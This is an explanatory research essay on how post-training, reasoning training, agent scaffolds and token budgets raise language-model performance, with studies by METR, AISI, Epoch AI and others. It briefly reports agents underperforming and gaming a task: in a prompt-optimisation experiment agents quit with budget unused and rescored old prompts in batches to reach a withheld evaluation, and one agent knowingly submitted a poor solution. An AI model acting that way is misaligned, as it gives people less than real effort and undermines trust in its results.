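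Short reasoning training on familiar kinds of problem seems mostly to make a model more reliable. It can also add new solutions when the problems are just beyond the model's ability and the training runs long enough. The compute-equivalent gain is the same in either case because it depends only on the score. Getting the benefit of many attempts without the training requires a way to identify the correct one, and most tasks have no answer key.

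### Understated baselines

Some reported gains from reinforcement learning were overstated because researchers had tested the original model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven widely shared papers with the original models' official scores, or with standardised tests by other researchers. Most of the papers had scored the original model too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when tested properly.

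One of these papers, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when training rewarded correct answers, and 21.4 points when rewards were random. It put the model's score before this training at about 49%. Chen and colleagues measured the same model at 64.5% by accepting a correct answer in any box in its response, a looser rule than usual. From that starting point, random rewards would have added about 6 points and correct ones about 13.

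Subtracting one study's baseline from another's result could be unfair, because a more generous scoring rule might have raised the trained models' scores too. But Chen and colleagues scored their own model by the same rule before and after training, and it gained 13 points. That gain agrees with the difference between the studies, which suggests that more than half of the original improvement from correct rewards came from learning to present answers in the expected way.

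An error of this size greatly changes the compute-equivalent gain. If tenfold training compute added 10 points, a gain of 28.8 points would equal about 760 times the training compute, and a gain of 13 points would equal 20 times. Chandak and colleagues point out that ordinary fixes, such as a few solved examples, the recommended sampling settings and a better program for reading the answers, would have recovered much of the difference without training. They show that several papers lacked the evidence for their claims about reinforcement learning, not that the method is useless. These particular errors don't affect Ho and Berg's estimates, which rest on different models and tests.

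### How small the extra compute is

Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models they studied had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. Few developers publish this figure. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. If the gain from reasoning training is 10, dividing by 1.2 to account for that extra compute leaves a net gain of about 8.

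Some reasoning models used much less compute. The reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took under 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning the share was under 0.01%. Before that, Nvidia had trained its model on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft had trained its model on reasoning written by o3-mini. These percentages exclude the compute used to train R1 and o3-mini, and a developer at the frontier has no better model whose reasoning it can train on.

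Compute for reasoning training rose quickly at the frontier. OpenAI showed that it had used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, which was released four months earlier, and Epoch AI takes this to mean compute for reasoning training. If o1's reasoning training used the same share of pre-training compute as R1's, o3's would have used twice as much compute as its pre-training, but if o1's share was only 1%, o3's was 10%. Outsiders don't know which is closer.

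Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers once used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. With the new reasoning training, they could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to fine-tune now costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to fine-tune. OpenAI therefore focused on post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks with less training compute.

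That tenfold saving covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and some of that spending is on experiments to get post-training to work. The saving is also a rough estimate from limited data, much like Ho and Berg's, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

Reasoning training added little to total compute mainly because it started small. When it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase, from 10% to 100%, adds about 80%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord points to an xAI chart suggesting that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

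Ord also argues that the returns on reinforcement learning are poor. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning gave about half the gain for the same proportional increase, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much of it. The comparisons of o1 with o3, and of o3 with GPT-5, fit the same pattern. Each apparent tenfold increase in training improved results about as much as letting the older model generate three times as many tokens.

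Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but questions the figure of 10,000. The figure comes from a few points on charts whose axes originally had no numbers, and other work at smaller scales has found that a better algorithm can more than double the slope. Running costs also fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the total cost fell threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Long reasoning is therefore expensive when a new ability first appears, but much cheaper a year or two later.

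In the available figures for 2026, the extra compute is no longer small. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly moving out of reach for groups with modest resources, as pre-training had by early 2023.

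Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. The total includes reinforcement learning, for which the company gave no separate figure. Developers can therefore still make large improvements without ever larger training runs, though better pre-training methods may have contributed as much as reasoning training.

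Forecasters should also calculate the gain differently when reinforcement learning takes a high share of the compute. When it took 1%, they could treat the original and the trained model as having the same C. If it takes half, they have to compare the trained model with one that used twice as much pre-training. Otherwise, a developer who only moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning will seem to have improved the model without using more compute.

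## Agents built on GPT-4 and later models

Reasoning training improves what a model can work out in one response. Some tasks also require actions, such as repairing a server or running an experiment, and a language model on its own can only write text. A program called a scaffold carries out what the model writes, and researchers call the two together an agent.

Developers now train models to act as agents, much as they earlier trained them to write out their reasoning, so a better scaffold should add less than it once did. That is usually true on ordinary programming tasks, but some 2026 experiments still found that a new prompt or scaffold could double a score.

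### How a scaffold works

Suppose the task is to repair a web server that won't start. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that contains the task, a list of tools and the format for requesting them. The model replies with a request to print the server's error log. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The log shows that another program is using the server's port, so the model requests a list of running programs. This continues until the model submits its work or uses up its tokens.

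ReAct, which Zhou and colleagues combined with LATS, is a simple loop of this kind. Other scaffolds add file editors, to-do lists, or extra copies of the model that propose and check actions.

Long runs take more compute than their length suggests because the model rereads the history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 31,000 tokens after 31 steps, but the model has read about 500,000 in total. Storing the processed history avoids much of the repeated work. When the history no longer fits in the model's input, the scaffold has to drop old steps or have the model summarise them, which developers call compaction.

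A scaffold can help even if it adds no tools. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can carry out each step of a scaffold's procedure may still be unable to do the whole procedure at once. Written reasoning helps for a similar reason.

The compute-equivalent gain is hard to define for a scaffold, because no model can restart a server without one, however much compute it was trained with. Davidson and colleagues instead compare one agent with another, but the gain then depends on which agent is the baseline. A good scaffold has a very large gain over a broken one and may have none over a simple loop that works.

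### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measured how much agents gained from OpenAI's fine-tuning and how much from METR's own work on the scaffold. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, which included solving programming puzzles, fixing broken servers, keeping a program running while another tried to shut it down, and answering hard science questions with a web browser. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total score, and cybersecurity and machine learning only 3%. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by that point.

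METR built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the last:

1. The basic scaffold let the model run Bash commands and Python code, which it requested in plain text.
2. The chat scaffold used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in syntax for calling tools.
3. The "all tools" scaffold added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images, along with adjusted prompts.
4. The last scaffold had the model propose eight actions at every step, and took the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of the acting model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

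With the basic scaffold, GPT-4's base model completed 5% of the tasks, even though its prompt included a demonstration of agent behavior. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned, completed 30%. METR then improved the scaffold for that version, which raised its score to 38%. The margins of error are 2 points for the base model's score and 6 for the other two scores.

OpenAI's fine-tuning was worth 26 points before rounding, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 inside the most elaborate scaffold. If that replacement stands for ten times the training compute, as the outside estimates in Davidson and colleagues' survey suggest, METR's 8 points are equivalent to about

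10^(8/26) ≈ 2

times the training compute. This is a very rough conversion, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differ in more than compute. The 8 points were also not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. On the other hand, an experiment with 195 tasks can easily miss a real gain of that size.

The extra score also required more compute at inference. Agents with the reward model used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because the reward model had to process everything too.

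Changing the scaffold lowered the score more easily than it raised it. METR ran two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold. METR left out LATS because that agent needs feedback on several submissions, which the tasks didn't allow.

METR gives reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to be about the right difficulty for these agents, and it included some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. This selection exaggerates the differences between agents in that range. METR also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so the 5% could probably have been higher.

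Other weaknesses could make the estimates too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered supervised training but no reinforcement learning. It also never trained the model on human demonstrations of good actions. Few of the tasks involved dangerous skills, where OpenAI may have done less training and left more room for improvement. METR also put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have come closer to GPT-4, making METR's 8 points a larger fraction of the gap between them. If the gap were 16 points instead of 26, the 8 points would be worth a factor of about 3.

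METR concluded, tentatively, that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned the model competently for such work.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised their programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models. METR still tested most models in general-purpose scaffolds. Some people suspected that this understated what the models could do, and in February 2026 METR checked whether it did.

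It compared time horizons, measured in human working time at a 50% success rate, between Claude Code and ReAct for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and between Codex and Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice before every action, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million.

Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Each sample imitates a rerun of the experiment. A program draws results at random from the real ones, repeating some and omitting others, and recalculates both horizons. The larger the share of samples in which one scaffold wins, the stronger the evidence that its horizon is longer. The near-even split between Claude Code and ReAct is no real evidence that either has the longer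 horizon. Triframe's wins in the other 85.5% of samples are some evidence that it outperforms Codex, but researchers usually want about 97.5% before they call a difference significant.

These percentages don't measure the size of a difference. A result near 50% means the two estimates are about equal, but it doesn't show how precise they are, so the true difference could still be moderate.

The transcripts suggest that the result came from running Claude Code and Codex without a user, even though people usually check in on their work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to be the cause. Claude Code's horizon had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, but it barely changed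 when METR repeated the run with 32 million.

The comparison has other limits. GPT-5-Codex, a related OpenAI model, might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubts that its time horizon would be more than twice as long. METR's adaptations of the two products were still rough. METR also compared each product with the simple scaffold that preliminary runs suggested was better for its model, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. So its finding that a simple loop can match a commercial scaffold may not hold for loops that suit the model less well.

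### A task on which prompts and resets doubled the score

In an experiment from June 2026, an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, had to find a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems a hidden judge would like. The agent could ask the judge to score only a fixed number of sample poems. General prompts and context resets together roughly doubled the final result at every budget of scored poems.

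The most useful prompt was a short note saying that the agent could learn the judge's taste from the scores, that a nearly perfect prompt existed, and that an average score of around 4 was far from the best possible. With a budget of 1,000 scored poems, that note alone raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experiment's normalised scale. Opus 4.6 also improved, by learning more from each scored poem rather than having more poems scored. With a budget of 10,000, it wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens.

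Agents with large budgets tended to stop with much of the budget left, and clearing their history helped. In one version, whenever an agent submitted its work, the scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh one that had only a summary, the saved prompt and the files. In another, the scaffold compacted the history every 40,000 tokens. These methods improved the result even at a budget of 1,000 scores, most of which agents already used, but the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens.

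Making the agent continue didn't work well. One scaffold responded to every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent declared that it had nothing left to improve, with more than half of its budget unused on average. Another scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its budget, and the agents responded by rescoring old prompts in huge batches. Adding a manager agent to divide the budget among other agents didn't help either, nor did a long prompt explaining what it means to really try.

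The note about learnability is partly a hint. The researchers knew that a nearly perfect prompt existed, and an agent told this has good reason to reject a mediocre solution. Someone with a new problem usually wouldn't know whether it had a solution. A tester could still add the note to every task, but might waste compute on impossible ones. The experiment covered five judges but only one kind of task, so a doubling on other kinds of task would need separate evidence.

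Anthropic had seen a similar benefit from clearing the history. Its Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, and Anthropic found that compaction alone wasn't enough, so it added full context resets. Such fixes may not last. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do by itself, and that these can go out of date as models improve.

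### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

These results may differ because developers have probably trained their models on many software tasks and few that involve guessing a judge's taste in poems. Outsiders can't check this directly, but gains from scaffolds vary greatly between tasks, even for one model. *Self-Harness* (2026) revised scaffolds automatically, then tested them on tasks not used in the revision. With the revised scaffolds, GLM-5, an open model, gained 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified (real bugs in Python projects), 14 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 37 on AppWorld (tasks using simulated apps).

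On familiar programming tasks, good scaffolds now give similar scores. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.) The simplest of the three, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line, yet it came within 2 points of the best scaffold for every model. Across all attempts, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model explained 2.7%.

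However, the scores are so close to 100% that percentage-point differences understate the effect. Moving Kimi K3 from Pi to OpenCode cut its failure rate from 4.0% to 2.3%, a reduction of over 40%, and the same change cut Inkling's failure rate by nearly half. On harder tasks, Kimi K3's difference might have been much larger than 1.7 points.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that the type of task also affects which models benefit. On bug-fixing, an elaborate scaffold mostly helped weaker models. OpenHands beat mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. On open-ended tasks, such as generating a whole program, stronger models made better use of the extra tools. Adding five components to mini-swe-agent raised Qwen3.7-Max's program-generation score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2.

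The most reliable components were structured tools and helpers designed for the task. Compaction sometimes lowered scores, although it had helped with the poems. These results may not conflict, because a summary can lose many of a program's details, whereas the poetry agent could keep its best prompt in a file.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but found that this did not hold in general. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and several steps of work. At the second difficulty level, the scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models tested, by 28 points, but changed GPT-5.5's score by only 6.

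The figure of 28 is probably too high as a measure of the scaffolds' effect alone. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as wrong halves the difference to 14. The plain loop also had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds. Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off, so a scaffold with a separate planning step may have restored some of that reasoning.

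### Weak and strong baselines

The measured gain from a new scaffold may depend as much on the effort put into the baseline as on the effort put into the new scaffold. METR's 2026 comparison started from scaffolds that METR had already found to suit each model. *Meta-Harness* (2026) also started from strong hand-built scaffolds and searched automatically for better ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 74.7% to 76.4%. Even with the much weaker Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, only 2.1 points above the next-best reported agent.

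Changing the scaffold raises a model's score much more when the original scaffold suits the model badly. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce results from scientific papers by running the original code. GPT-5.4 completed 51.3% of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold, and 94.9% with Codex. Opus 4.6, however, completed all of them with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code.

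According to the logs, GPT-5.4 did worse in CORE-Agent because it read answers from images of charts in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Reading charts worked well when the original code had run without errors, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code. Every task that failed in one scaffold was solved in at least one other, so a tester who used only CORE-Agent would have reported a gap in GPT-5.4's abilities that changing the scaffold could close.

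*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar cases. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming, and 12% in a generalist one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 68% and 34%. Gaps like these show how much a poorly matched scaffold can lower a model's score, but they are little evidence of how much further a good scaffold could be improved.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that when teams submitted the same model to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in different scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. But when a team submitted the same model and scaffold again later, the scores still differed by a median of 5.4 points. In the largest case, three submissions listing the same model and scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. The teams may have changed their scaffolds between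 submissions, and some teams put in far more work than others.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tried to separate the contributions of the model and the scaffold statistically. In the part of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard where several models share several scaffolds, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures were 88%, 8% and 4%.

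A share of 14% can still be a large effect because the models differ so widely. Bulut estimates that a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to about 72%. But the estimate comes from only 35 runs, and the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

Testers can avoid the worst mismatches without much work. METR now tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs the full test on separate tasks, so that choosing the scaffold doesn't inflate the test score. How much a second scaffold would change the results depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) rated how consistently models rank across scaffolds, and got 0.85 for the original version of Nadgir and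 colleagues' benchmark but only 0.15 for a set of web-browsing tasks.

### Token budgets

A scaffold also determines how many tokens a model may use and how efficiently it uses them. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Scaffolds with similar success rates under a generous token budget can therefore have very different success rates under a tight one.

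In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), who work mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how scores change when a tester raises the token budget and lets the agent submit repeatedly. Raising the budget from the usual maximum of about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. These results fit METR's finding that quadrupling the tokens made little difference to Claude Code, since METR's software tasks already had a large budget.

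Part of the improvement on the expert questions comes from generous scoring. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, and in half of the runs the agent was told whether each answer was correct. The gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 points without it. Achieving even the smaller gain in practice would require someone to pick out the right answer from the agent's submissions.

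Token budgets have the largest effect in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model broke into one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can when breaking into a computer.

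Where no compute-equivalent gain is available, time horizons can express an improvement in months of progress instead. Using the smaller token budget, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. An increase from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings, so using twenty times the tokens lengthened the horizon as much as about 13 months of new models would have. However, the same sevenfold increase would represent fewer months with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, because AISI's trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at that budget.

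## Thousands of open-weight models at equal pre-training compute

Most of the gains described so far were measured on one model or a few. Researchers can also compare thousands of finished models, because many developers let anyone download and fine-tune their models' parameters. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026), Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Sham Kakade used about 7,000 of these open-weight models to study what score a developer with a given pre-training budget can expect after post-training. About 5,000 of the results came from Hugging Face's public leaderboards, and the team tested another 2,400 models with the same software.

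### The attainable score

Among models with about the same pre-training compute, the 98th percentile on a benchmark is the score that 98% of them don't exceed. Calculating it at every level of compute gives a boundary, which shows what a very good but not unique fine-tune achieves.

The best model would be a worse guide. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best scores from models built on the same base were 36% and 8%. The highest score also tends to rise simply because more people try.

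Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe the boundary with an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the floor, and L is the height from floor to ceiling. a shifts the climb towards lower or higher compute. β sets how steeply the curve climbs, and it can't be negative, so the curve never falls.

Ordinary curve fitting would put the curve through the middle of the data. To put it near the top, the team penalised a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it (0.98 against 0.02). The two pulls balance when about 2% of the models are above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute of Olmo 3's pre-training, the fitted boundaries are:

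| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Logic and language | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56.3 |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 42.4 |

To test whether the boundaries hold over time, the team fitted them to the models from one period and checked them against the next, using four periods that ended in March 2025. If a boundary held exactly, 98% of the newer models would score on or below it. The actual share was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. The boundary was stable on four of the six benchmarks, but too many newer models beat it on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval. The boundaries also held for most models released up to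 March 2026. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute, probably in large part because of reasoning training.

### Knowledge and mathematics

Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training adds little there, but they score far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The effects of Minerva's training also varied widely between benchmarks, but this pattern holds across many open-weight model families and the whole range of compute.

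A second fit, by model size and date, shows the same contrast. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores about 10%, it rose from 15% to 52%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't remove larger models' advantage on knowledge.

These figures compare models of equal size, not equal compute. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro can therefore come from extra pre-training, even if the boundary at fixed compute hardly moved.

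In the late period, doubling a model's size adds about three times as many points on MMLU-Pro as on MATH Level 5. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 94% on MATH Level 5 has little left to gain. In log-odds, which correct for this, size matters more on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro.

The test format may matter even more. On MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MuSR, Hugging Face's software compares the probabilities a model gives to the options, which leaves no room for written reasoning. The model writes out a response only on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks on which post-training helped most. When Aali and colleagues let models reason on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored 68.6% with its best prompt, well above the 52% described as attainable with 13 billion parameters. So "attainable" means attainable under the leaderboard's test conditions, and the boundary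 probably understates how much post-training helps on knowledge questions that also require some reasoning.

### What the comparison can't show

Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied models that other people had built. Developers with more compute may also have better data and more experienced engineers, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if one developer repeated the same training with ten times the compute.

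The distance from a base model to the boundary compares one base model with nearly the best of many fine-tuning attempts, so it doesn't measure how much a typical fine-tune would gain. The number of attempts also varies widely. The leaderboard data include 633 versions of Llama 3 8B but only a few dozen of Llama 3 70B. The boundary is therefore less certain for large models, and a new training recipe could raise it.

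The compute figures cover only the base model's pre-training. They leave out fine-tuning and any larger model that wrote the training examples.

The 98th percentile also protects only against rare distortions. One model trained on the test questions hardly moves it, but a practice shared by more than 2% of developers can. Well over 2% of developers prepare their models for the kind of question in a benchmark.

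### Training on the test task

By late 2023, some developers were adding instructions and answers to their pre-training text, or rewriting documents as questions. Others tested different mixes of data and chose the one with the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls these practices "training on the test task", which isn't cheating, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

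In work first posted in July 2024, the team compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. At equal pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through the data three times. For the larger set, about 200 million tokens, this adds only 0.03% to the training of a model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both benchmarks.

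The team also created such a lead by fine-tuning some of the older models on the task data. These models scored 9 points higher than the untouched versions on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. After the team gave both groups the same further fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

On MMLU, much of the newer models' lead came from being better at multiple-choice questions. When the testing program compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of asking for a letter, the lead was only 0.8 points. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use full answers, newer models had almost no lead until the researchers put the questions in MMLU's format. They then led by 12 and 11 points. Only the format had changed, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

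Task training also reduced the pre-training compute at which older models started to score above chance on MMLU. Without it, they needed about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After training on 64,000 task examples, they needed about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 23 times less. A little familiarity with the task can therefore make models look much more efficient, although the factor of 23 applies only to the point where scores start to rise.

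### Is equal preparation fair?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation for the test task, since nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on it. They compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare.

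This is a fair way to compare base models, because developers nearly always fine-tune them before use. It is less useful to someone who will use a model without fine-tuning it. That person benefits if a newer model answers multiple-choice questions reliably and an older one doesn't, even if fine-tuning could easily remove the difference.

Equal scores after preparation also don't prove that the models knew the same things before it. A set of 600,000 mathematics problems is large enough to teach methods as well as the answer format, so the older models may have learned from it what the newer ones had already learned in pre-training. The evidence that the newer models led only because they were familiar with the test is stronger on MMLU, where changing the format was enough to remove their lead.

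Preparation data also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

The researchers propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question with reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's own questions, where the training rewards answers that agree with the majority of its attempts. Changing the first question moved the MATH-500 score by less than a point. When the researchers trained the model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, it scored nearly the same on both.

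In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in this way, the lead almost disappeared. Some of the 27 points may have come from poorly tested baselines, which Chandak and colleagues found in other papers on reinforcement learning. The preparation also does more than introduce the format. Majority voting raised Minerva's scores a great deal, so training a model towards its own majority answers should raise its mathematics scores too. The result shows that a method that takes little compute can match many elaborate ones, but not that models learn nothing from the elaborate methods.

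One model in the comparison, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by R1, kept its lead. This fits Yue and colleagues' results on distillation.

### How fast the compute needed for a fixed score falls

These findings affect estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of between 27 and 216,000.

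The estimates measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put results from 38 benchmarks on a single scale.

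The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI analyzed models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score levels, it found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and drew a trend line through them over time.

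| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Includes post-training gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | No |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 2 to 40 | Some |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Some |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | Yes |
| MIRI, median of its lines | 16 | | Yes |
| MIRI, weighted average of its lines | 60 | | Yes |

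(The ranges for the first two rows come from Epoch AI's collection of estimates. MIRI's overall guess is 20, with a range of 2 to 200.)

Including post-training can explain much of the difference between 3 and 10. If reasoning training gave a tenfold gain, as Ho and Berg estimated, and that gain came over two years, it added a factor of about 3.2 a year. Multiplying that by 3 gives about 9.5. But reasoning training was a single large advance, and the yearly rate would stay that high only if developers kept finding advances of similar size.

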